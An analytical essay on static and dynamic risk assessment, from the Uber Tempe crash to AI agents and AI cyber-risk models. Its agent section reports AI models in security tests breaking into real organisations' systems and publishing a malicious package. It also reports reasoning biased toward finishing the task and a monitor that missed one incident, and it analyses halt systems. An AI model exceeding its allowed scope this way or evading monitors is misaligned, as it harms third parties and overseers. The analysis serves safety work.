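Many automotive risk models focus on component failures. In *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), for example, the basic events are failures of hardware and of the functions that run on it. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a model of that kind could include the order and timing of every failure and still miss this accident.

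A dynamic study of an automated car, published the month after the crash, had a similar gap. Hejase, Kurt and colleagues used the same kind of cell-based Markov model as the feedwater researchers in *Identification of Risk Significant Automotive Scenarios Under Hardware Failures* (2018). Their simulated car approached a stationary vehicle, and only its brakes could fail. In the simulation, a brake fault during the approach led to a collision, so they made the car start braking 30 metres away instead of 20. The model then had no significant path to a collision.

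Their probabilities are less convincing than the design change. They appear to have applied an hourly failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ to each time step of two-thirds of a second, which would make the probability per step thousands of times too high. The correct value would be about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, far below the cutoff of 10⁻⁸, so the program would have discarded the sequence that led to the improvement. The finding about braking distance was useful despite this probable error.

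A reviewer could have found the problem with the Tempe car's one-second delay with pencil and paper. At 43 mph, the car covers about 63 feet in a second, almost its entire stopping distance. The rule was also illogical, because if braking within the limits cannot prevent a collision now, it cannot do so a second later, when the car is closer. Automatic braking after the delay could therefore help only if the hazard had moved or the system had changed its assessment.

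The loss of tracking history is harder to judge from documents alone. A reviewer who asked what happens when an object's classification changes would have found that the software discards the object's tracking history, but not how often the classification would change for a person with a bicycle at night. Answering that requires track tests, recorded drives or a simulator that runs the real software on realistic sensor data. A dynamic PRA that represented the software only by a probability of "correct classification" would not have revealed the problem.

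Someone would also have had to choose the right scenario. Uber knew about this one. It used motorised dummies to train operators for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But the company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. A proper design review and a few track tests would probably have found both flaws without a full dynamic PRA.

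After the crash, Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. The company reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This supports the changes taken together but does not show which mattered most. Uber could have found out by restoring the old rules one at a time and replaying the data.

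### Choosing the length of a delay

Whether to remove the delay also depends on how much harm unnecessary braking would cause. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB does not link these to false alarms, but unnecessary hard braking would add to that risk. If there are 1,000 false alarms for every real emergency, removing the delay reduces total harm only if an unnecessary stop causes, on average, less than a thousandth of the harm that earlier braking prevents in a real emergency. Simulation and driving data can help estimate both amounts.

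Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash, so this does not show that the change would work as well at higher speeds.

Acting sooner can also be more dangerous. In San Francisco in 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but still hit them. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the robotaxi then almost immediately began a manoeuvre intended to reach a safe state, before remote staff could assess the situation, and dragged the pedestrian underneath it. This was the software equivalent of an operator's error of commission, and a delay could have helped.

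### Why driving is easier to analyse than other AI tasks

Speed and friction determine a car's stopping distance, so an analyst can calculate the deadline for braking without understanding the software. Engineers can also replay a recorded scene with different software rules. Once the car brakes under the new rules, the recorded sensor data no longer match its position, but a simulator can calculate what the sensors would have detected. The main uncertainty is how other people would have behaved. In its 20 simulations, Volvo assumed that the pedestrian kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed.

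An AI agent that works on computer systems has no equivalent of a car's stopping distance, because the time available to stop it depends on what it does next and how quickly other systems carry out its commands. Its incidents are also harder to replay, because a small change can make the agent act differently, and the recorded responses then no longer apply.

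## AI agents with access to live systems: can they be stopped in time?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting on a computer and reading the result of each action before choosing the next. In 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of agents that had reached live systems when they should not have. Human mistakes before the agents started, and slow detection afterwards, mattered much more than the seconds it takes to stop an agent. An agent's next action can depend heavily on what it has already done, which is a better argument for dynamic modelling than the time needed to stop it.

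### Four incidents in Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can break into computers by hiding a piece of secret information on a fictional target and asking the model to retrieve it. Its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes four cases in which models broke into real organisations' systems during these exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises in all four cases. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but the connection was open.

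The report gives the most detail about a run by the model Claude Mythos 5:

| Point in the run | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before the start | The test environment has an open internet connection, and the prompt denies it |
| Action 30 | The model reaches the real internet |
| Actions 60–69 | It decides to publish a malicious software package |
| Actions 81–82 | It notes that the internet may be real, then concludes that it is simulated |
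| About action 1,400 | It publishes the package, and 15 outside systems install it |
| Within an hour of publication | The public software repository removes the package |
| Action 1,881 | The session times out |

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew about the open connection until 23 July, when Anthropic began reviewing old runs because of an incident at OpenAI. Within a day, the review found three incidents, the earliest from April. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January.

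The other models reached a similar result in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, searched for it, and broke into unrelated systems nearby. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

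### A mistake that was there from the start

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. In a fault tree for these incidents, the open connection would appear in every minimal cut set, alongside the model's attack on an outside system and the lack of anyone watching. Closing the connection would therefore remove the whole risk, and the tree does not need to represent time to show this. A faster way to stop the model would not have helped while nobody knew it needed to be stopped.

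The mistake also affected many runs at once. The four incidents involved seven runs, and four of those runs were repeats of one exercise and attacked the same company. An analyst who treated each run as an independent chance of failure would badly underestimate the probability of several incidents occurring together. This is an ordinary common-cause failure, which static PRA can include.

Static PRA has a standard formula for a fault that stays hidden until someone checks. If faults arise at random at a rate λ and checks are a time τ apart, the fault is present for about λτ/2 of the time, provided λτ is small. If a connection were mistakenly left open once a year (an illustrative rate), it would be open about 4% of the time with monthly checks and about 1% with weekly checks. A check before the first run is better still if the mistake occurred during set-up.

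A second lasting flaw in the prompts was that none of them specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. In its July account, Anthropic wrote that stating this clearly would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether.

It is less clear how an event tree should treat the model's belief that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic presented that belief as the reason for the attacks. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed, and that their reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It had rerun Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. An event tree that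 counted this recognition as a success would make the same mistake as one that counted late detection as a success in the Tempe collision.

### Where the order of events mattered

The research model's incident depended on whether the model finished before the test environment automatically shut down the target machine at 24 hours. The model had not finished by then. If it had, it would have had no reason to look elsewhere. The incident runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so the limit was likely to interrupt some of them.

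Anthropic tested a remedy by rerunning the model with an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the reruns began at the point where the model found that its target was gone, it always gave up within four turns (rounds of reasoning and action). When they began later, after the model had started looking for alternatives and was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

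The order of events mattered here, as it does when a switch can fail before or after the pump it controls, and a static tree could include it with one question about whether the target shuts down before the model finishes. The test designers could also fix the problem simply, by keeping the target running longer or by allowing the model from the start to end the task.

### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

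OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The main remedy was again to remove a connection, so OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access. Its strongest models also continually test the containment.

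During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI would like these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. It acknowledged that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear safety cases would be difficult.

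OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central program that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. Each time a job requests more output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if someone has cancelled the job. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI hopes to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down, the software rejects all requests by default.

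### A race between harm and the halt order

Suppose an agent will eventually do harm unless someone stops it. The time until harm is exponentially distributed with a mean of *T* seconds. The time until a monitor detects the problem is also exponentially distributed, with a mean of 60 seconds, and halting the agent then takes another 35 seconds. *T* and the 60-second mean are illustrative.

If detection takes *d* seconds, the agent keeps working for *d* + 35 seconds, and the probability that it has done no harm by then is e^(−(*d* + 35)/*T*). Averaging this over all possible values of *d* gives e^(−35/*T*)/(1 + 60/*T*). The probability that harm comes first is therefore

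1 − e^(−35/*T*)/(1 + 60/*T*).

| Mean time to harm, *T* | Harm comes first | Harm comes first if the halt is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 300 seconds | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 1 hour | 0.026 | 0.016 |

A static event tree can reproduce any of these results if the analyst adds a branch labelled "agent halted before harm" and enters 0.26 or 0.90 as its probability of failure. If one job in a thousand takes a harmful course (also an illustrative figure), the tree gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ or 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ harmful outcomes per job. Analysts use the same kind of calculation for a crew restoring power before a reactor core overheats. Assuming that every halt takes exactly 95 seconds, the average in this example, gives similar probabilities of 0.27 and 0.96.

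The shape of the distribution matters more than that shortcut. An exponential distribution makes harm most likely at the start, but many harmful plans need several steps. If harm requires five successive steps, each taking an exponential time with a mean of 60 seconds, the average is still 300 seconds. But the probability that harm occurs before the agent is stopped falls from 0.26 to about 0.06, because the agent rarely completes all five steps quickly. An analyst who knows only the average could be wrong by a factor of more than four, whether the model is static or dynamic.

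The formula also assumes that every alert leads to a halt. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures include an alert that did not lead to the expected stop. If one alert in ten fails this way and the agent carries on, the probability of harm at *T* = 300 rises from 0.26 to 0.33. That increase is nearly as large as the effect of the 35-second delay, and halting the agent faster would not remove it.

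### The hour before the 35 seconds

People take much longer to respond than Control Room does. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't.

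If both steps take the full half-hour, the agent has an hour and 35 seconds before it is halted. With a mean time to harm of ten hours, the probability of harm before the halt is 0.096, compared with 0.095 if the final halt is instant. With a mean of 300 seconds, harm is almost certain either way. The 35 seconds therefore matter only when software can order the halt without waiting for people and harm typically follows within minutes. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room's monitoring software can pause a job directly if the risk seems high enough.

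Automatic halts also interrupt harmless work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier monitor that could pause long-running sessions. OpenAI deliberately made the first version conservative and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The company estimated in August that monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

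Detection has sometimes taken far longer than an hour. In the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review, models gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main attack began on 8 July and that OpenAI's internal monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days later, so saving 35 seconds would have made no difference.

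A one-hour response might have stopped the Mythos 5 model before it published its package. The model decided to publish before action 70 and succeeded around action 1,400. If its actions were evenly spaced over a run of at least ten hours, at least about seven hours passed between the two. Stopping the model after publication would not have recalled the package, because other computers could install and run it without further output from the model. The deadline in a static tree should therefore be publication, not the end of the run.

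### When every history needs its own probability

A branch probability is easy to use when it stays the same whatever happened earlier. Anthropic's experiments suggest that for an agent, it can change within a few turns. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which the model stopped |
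|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Suppose an operator issues such a reminder every four turns. If dangerous actions are equally likely on each turn, the average probability of stopping is 57.5%, and a static tree can use that figure. If they tend to come just before the next reminder, the probability of stopping is 40%, and if they come just after one, it is 90%. The probability that the model continues ranges from 10% to 60%, depending only on how recently the operator issued a reminder.

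Detection can also depend on history. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run, and found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. The model's error and the monitor's failure then have a common cause. As an illustration, if a fifth of dangerous runs contain the claim that everything is simulated, and the monitor misses all of those but only 5% of other dangerous runs, its true miss rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, nearly five times the 5% figure. OpenAI describes a different problem, in which each action looks acceptable on its own but the sequence leads to a result that nobody would approve. A monitor that checks actions one at a time would pass them all.

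An agent's access can also change during a run. In the Mythos 5 incident, one outside system that installed the package leaked credentials that gave the model access to another system. The harm a later action could do therefore depended on the access the model had already gained.

An analyst can add a branch to a static tree for any one of these effects, but the tree becomes impractical when the effects act together over many steps. With three possible results for each action, ten actions produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, histories, and the Mythos 5 run had 1,881 actions. Each history might need its own probability for the next branch.

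A dynamic model can reduce the number of histories by merging those that leave the agent in a similar state. For example, the analyst might record how recently the agent received a reminder (five categories), how strong the evidence is that its surroundings are real (three), what access it has gained (four), whether it has already done harm (two), and the monitor's status (three: quiet, alert raised or awaiting a human decision). These categories give 5 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 360 states, few enough for a Markov model like those in the feedwater studies.

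It is hard to know whether these 360 states are the right ones. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this reached about 88% soon after the model committed to its plan, then fell to about 15% by action 250. It dropped to nearly zero after the software summarised the earlier part of the run to save space, then rose to about 40% after a second summary. Two runs with identical events could therefore produce different answers because of how the software summarised them, and the 360 states leave that out. A model's answers about harm also predict its actions imperfectly, so the analyst would have to test whether the summaries change its actions too.

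### Measuring an agent by replaying it

Nobody can put the same reactor crew in the same situation hundreds of times, so Acosta and Siu had to estimate crew probabilities by judgement. With an AI agent, a developer can save the text of a run, change one detail, and generate many continuations, much as a dynamic event tree branches. Anthropic used this method to explain its incidents, but the results could also be used to estimate branch probabilities.

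These probabilities still need careful interpretation. When Anthropic replayed the research model from near the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one reduced this to zero, while adding a statement to the model's reasoning that the situation was real raised it to 100%. Anthropic did not know whether the model's successive decisions to stop or continue were independent.

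The long-run risk depends heavily on whether the chance of stopping recurs as a run continues. If the model has a 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, the probability that it is still running after 400 actions is 0.945⁴⁰, or about 0.10. If instead 5.5% of runs stop within the first ten actions and the rest never stop, that probability is 0.945. Both assumptions fit the ten-action replays equally well, and a dynamic risk assessment could use either one. Extending the replays to 100 actions would help to decide between them, because about 43% of runs should have stopped by then under the first assumption, but only 5.5% under the second.

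Longer replays are less realistic, however. The real systems from the incident are not available for testing, so another Claude model invents their replies, and its mistakes can accumulate. Anthropic also warns that a replay includes the earlier part of the run, and any harmful behavior there may encourage the model to continue it. Rebuilding the whole exercise avoids the second problem but still may not predict what the model would do on live systems.

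The analysis also requires many replays. Estimating a probability of 5.5% with a standard error of one-tenth its value takes about 1,700 replays. If each of the 360 states needed that many, the total would exceed 600,000, not counting the work of checking whether the states were well chosen. An analyst could avoid most of these replays by concentrating on the states that contribute most to the risk.

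The results also go out of date quickly. In a simulated exercise based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate on live systems could be different. If the live rates are similar to the simulated ones, a risk model built on replays of Mythos 5 would have overstated this probability for its successor by a factor of nearly three. Plant operators can use failure data for the same type of pump for decades, but an AI developer would have to repeat at least the most important replays for each new model.

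## Published AI risk models: would adding time improve them?

Two detailed attempts in 2025 to quantify AI risk were static and relied mainly on expert judgement, even though developers can replay an agent to measure how often it stops or carries on. Adding time to these models would do little to make their total risk estimates more reliable, because the other inputs are too uncertain. It could be more useful for showing which safeguards are worth having.

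### A ransomware attack as a chain of probabilities

The research organisation SaferAI models cyberattacks in which criminals or spies use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine of these models. Each estimates yearly economic damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

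In the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, a group of about ten criminals breaks in through a flaw in a web application, steals the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands payment. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, the group has a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running malicious code, a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights and a 65% chance of spreading to other machines. Five further steps have probabilities between 80% and 90%, and multiplying all nine gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. With ten groups making 200 attempts each and about $0.8 million in damage per success, the yearly loss is $102 million.

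Some of these inputs are little better than guesses. Three ways of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and Murray and colleagues chose 200. They say the estimate based on a group's working capacity could easily be wrong by a factor of about three.

They then asked experts how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular benchmark tasks. Nine people did this for the ransomware model. Murray and colleagues also used simulated experts, with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering in five different roles. The simulated experts gave these figures for AI at the level of October 2025:

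| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Probability of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.8 million |
| Total yearly loss, including ransoms | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |

The distributions are skewed, so multiplying their most likely values does not give the most likely total. The top of the total's 90% range is about 200 times the bottom, which puts each end a factor of about 14 from the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

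Even that range may be too narrow. The human experts expected AI to increase the risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. In two of the other models, the simulated experts' answers implied that AI at that level would reduce the total risk, because small decreases in several inputs multiplied into a large one. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the ones for attacks without AI. Murray and colleagues recommend using the results to set priorities and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

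### How the ransomware model handles time

The order of events hardly matters in this model, because each step either succeeds or fails and the probabilities multiply to the same product in any order. An attacker may need to move between machines many times, and moves become easier once one method has worked. The experts have to account for all of this in a single probability.

The probabilities also reflect attack speed. Murray and colleagues cite an average of about 17 hours from break-in to ransom demand, where major groups once spent days or weeks inside a network. They reason that a fast attacker will often finish before a small firm's staff respond to an alert. This is one of several reasons for the 50% chance (range 20% to 90%) of running malicious code. If AI halved the time an attack takes, an expert would have to guess how much to raise that figure.

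The model leaves out how defenders might respond to AI-assisted attacks, because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster. An analyst could add a new defence by lowering one of the probabilities, but it would be harder to show attackers and defenders continually reacting to each other. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which, and the arrows cannot form a loop. The analyst would therefore need a new copy of the variables for every time step.

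The simplicity is deliberate. The ransomware model has ten uncertain inputs and five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, in a process that takes weeks or months. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts to find nine who would take part. Separate estimates for fast, medium and slow attacks would raise the number of sets per expert from 50 to 150, and splitting those by whether an alert had already gone off would double it to 300.

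Some people doubt that even the current level of detail helps. The LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* proposes this kind of modelling, and a commenter guessed that asking experts directly for the yearly risk would work better. The question is open, but if the commenter is right, a dynamic version, which adds more detail, would probably do even worse.

### A broader method with coarser numbers

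*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of harm in less detail. An assessor works through a list of an AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and connections to the outside world, along with the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they write scenarios, using event trees to work forwards from the system and fault trees to work backwards from the harm. They give each scenario a severity level from one to six and a likelihood level from zero to eight. The top likelihood level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom covers anything below one in a trillion.

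The numbers come from both tests and judgement. If testers bypass a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor can use that as partial evidence for one step of a scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad probability bands because an exact figure for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise. They describe the method but leave full case studies for later, so the width of the bands is the best available guide to the method's uncertainty.

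A timing correction would often leave an estimate in the same band. Suppose a band spans a factor of ten and an estimate is equally likely to be anywhere in it on a logarithmic scale. Halving the estimate moves it into a lower band about 30% of the time, and dividing it by five does so about 70% of the time. Some bands must be wider than a factor of ten, since nine levels cover more than twelve orders of magnitude.

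Wisakanto and colleagues describe AI in terms that seem to call for a dynamic model. They say it has a "time-varying failure surface" because an AI system can discover and exploit new ways to fail, and they compare assessing its risks to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Yet assessors using their method estimate the likelihood of harm within a fixed period. In their example, the assessor multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that the misuse causes harm.

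Assessors are supposed to allow for dependence between the steps and for how often opportunities arise. More thorough versions of the method also describe how harm can accumulate or spread. Wisakanto and colleagues leave feedback loops to future network models. They chose breadth over depth, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

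Neither team proposes dynamic PRA for AI or argues against it. Wisakanto and colleagues list a review of dynamic methods in their references, and SaferAI thanks Nathan Siu among the advisers and reviewers of its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), without implying that he endorses it. *Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "dynamic risk assessment" in a different sense, to mean monitoring indicators such as unusual rates of requests and adjusting their weights as threats change. This can be useful for supervising a system, but it does not simulate how an accident unfolds.

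### Harms that grow by the hour

Time matters more when it determines the size of the harm. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that to cause $100 billion in damage, attackers would have to leave some 100 million people without power for about a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid. One way to do it would be to trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. If damage grows in proportion to the length of the blackout, restoring power after one day would reduce the loss to about $14 billion.

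Delay can do even more damage when the attack uses a worm, a program that copies itself. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models how AI might help attackers develop worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. To illustrate, if the number of infected machines doubled every hour, responding six hours later would multiply that number by 64, unless the worm ran out of vulnerable machines first.

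That is much larger than the two- to fivefold difference between static and dynamic estimates for station blackouts and pipe breaks. But the simulation would also magnify any error in the doubling time. A six-hour delay would multiply infections by only eight if the doubling time were two hours, but by about 4,000 if it were half an hour. Without knowing the doubling time, an analyst could show that delay is dangerous but could not estimate the damage.

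### Why AI could suit dynamic modelling better than reactors do

The strongest argument for dynamic models of AI is that software can act faster than people respond and can change its approach when something blocks it. A static model that gives each step one chance can badly underestimate a persistent attacker. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 10% of the time, and each failure has a 30% chance of getting the attacker expelled. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability

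0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.27.

If only 5% of failures lead to expulsion, the probability rises to 69%. The single-attempt figure of 10% is therefore too low by a factor of nearly seven in this case and nearly three in the other.

An analyst can put either result into a static tree, and Murray and colleagues already ask experts for one probability that covers repeated uses of a step. The formula fails when the attacker learns from each failure or the defender becomes more alert. A simulation can update both probabilities after every attempt, but someone has to supply the rules for doing so.

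Replaying a real agent avoids part of that problem, because the agent chooses its own actions instead of following branches the analyst has defined. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can create paths to failure that are missing from the analyst's diagrams, and a thousand runs of the agent might reveal some of them. The analyst must still provide a realistic environment and recognise the harm when it occurs, but does not need to list every route to it.

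Switching would also cost less than in nuclear power. AI has no comparable stock of static models, standards and trained reviewers, so developers could adopt dynamic methods without maintaining two sets of models. Wisakanto and colleagues' tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing when they published it, and GovAI notes that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might cause harm. But the lack of an established system also makes reviewing harder, since regulators would have to learn to check AI risk models of any kind.

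### What a simulation of an agent lacks

Engineers can test a plant simulator's equations against experiments, but there are no accepted equations for predicting a language model's behavior. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends treating agents built on these models as "black boxes lacking a theory of assured control". An analyst can run the agent itself instead of modelling it, but then learns only how it behaved in those runs.

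Running a test more times reduces sampling error but does not make the test more realistic. If an agent causes harm in 100 of 1,000 test runs, the estimated probability is 10%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. If the same agent would cause harm in 30% of real uses, that estimate is 20 percentage points too low despite its small standard error. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that tests can only establish a lower limit on a system's capabilities, and that testers struggle with models that can detect a test and adapt to it.

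The results may not stay valid for long either. Murray and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, solved about 20% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. By October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved at least 55%. In the ransomware model, the most likely yearly loss rises from $103 million with AI at the October 2025 level to $196 million with AI that solves every task in both of the model's benchmarks. This near doubling is as large as some of the timing corrections in the nuclear studies. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend considering a new assessment after every major model update. Repeating assessments that often would be much more expensive if each one required new simulations.

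*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, argues that classical PRA is a poor fit for language models without significant adaptation because it assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance. Dynamic models share this weakness, since adding time to a scenario does not reveal the failures that analysts missed. Only running the actual agent offers some chance of discovering them, and a developer can do that without calculating any probabilities.

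### Five uncertain inputs and one timing correction

A simple calculation shows how much a timing correction matters when the other inputs are this uncertain. Take a risk that is the product of five inputs, each uncertain by a factor of three either way at 90% confidence. This is the error that Murray and colleagues considered easily possible for the number of attacks. If the inputs are independent and lognormal (their logarithms follow a normal distribution), the uncertainty in the product is a factor of

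e^(√5 × ln 3) ≈ 12

either way. An estimate of $100 million then has a 90% range from about $9 million to $1.2 billion.

The same rule works well on the ransomware model. The four inputs in the table are uncertain by factors of about 3.9, 2.9, 5.9 and 2.6 either way. Combining them gives a factor of 14, the same as for the total. The agreement is partly luck, because the inputs are not exactly lognormal or independent.

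Suppose the five-input model ignores timing, which could raise or lower the result by an unknown factor. If that factor is up to two at 90% confidence, the overall uncertainty is a factor of 13 instead of 12, so a perfect analysis of timing would hardly narrow the range. If it is up to five, the overall uncertainty is a factor of 19, and a perfect analysis would reduce it to 12. Learning one of the original five inputs exactly would reduce 12 to 9. Timing can therefore deserve more attention than any other single input, but only if its effect could be large.

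If the analyst knows which way the static estimate is wrong, correcting it could matter to a decision even when the new range overlaps heavily with the old one. Suppose a regulator sets a limit at $300 million, and the static estimate is $100 million, uncertain by a factor of 12 either way. The probability that the true figure exceeds the limit is about 23%. If a dynamic analysis showed that the static estimate was too high by a factor of two, that probability would fall to 12%, and if it was too high by a factor of five, to 3.5%. Establishing such a correction would require reliable data on speeds and responses, which are usually as scarce as the other data the model needs.

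Dependence between the inputs can matter more than timing. If all five inputs are too high or too low together, the uncertainty is a factor of 3⁵, or 243, rather than the factor of 12 for independent inputs. This could happen if a more capable AI model attracted more attackers, let each attempt more attacks and improved their chances of success. A dynamic model that treated the inputs as independent would miss this extra uncertainty.

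*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) accounts for dependence between uncertain facts without simulating time. Its method calculates an upper limit on the risk from an agent's whole sequence of actions, and the limit holds however those facts are related. For example, an agent may be about to send a file when there is a 10% chance that the file is confidential and a 10% chance that the recipient is unauthorised. The chance of a leak is 1% if the two are independent, but 10% if confidential files are exactly the ones that go to unauthorised people. Using the higher figure is safer but blocks more harmless actions.

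### Ranking safeguards when the total is unreliable

A risk model can be useful even if its total is unreliable. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* compares AI risk models to WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study, and says that first estimates are likely to be imperfect but may still provide useful insights. This reasoning holds when the uncertain inputs affect every option equally. For example, a safeguard that halves criminal groups' chance of success halves the expected loss whether there are four groups or 58.

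Timing can improve such a ranking. For example, a firm might need 17 hours to stop an intruder: three for software to raise an alert, 12 for someone to look at it, and two to disconnect the affected machines. If attacks are equally likely to take any time between 7 and 27 hours (the average is the 17 hours that Murray and colleagues cite), half of them finish before the firm can stop them.

| Change | Attacks that finish in time | If attacks are twice as fast |
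|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| Disconnect machines in one hour instead of two | 45% | 100% |
| Look at alerts after six hours instead of 12 | 20% | 75% |

Checking alerts sooner is the better choice at both speeds, regardless of the number of criminals or the damage per attack. A static model with a single probability for "defenders respond in time" would not show which delay to shorten. But the table can be built from a timeline alone, without simulating the attacker's decisions.

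The ranking of the two changes is more reliable than the estimated benefit. If attacks became three times as fast, they would all finish within nine hours, and neither change would stop any of them. To stop them, the firm would have to shorten several delays at once or let software disconnect machines without waiting for staff. The firm can measure its delays from past alerts and practice exercises much more easily than it can estimate how many criminal groups are using AI.
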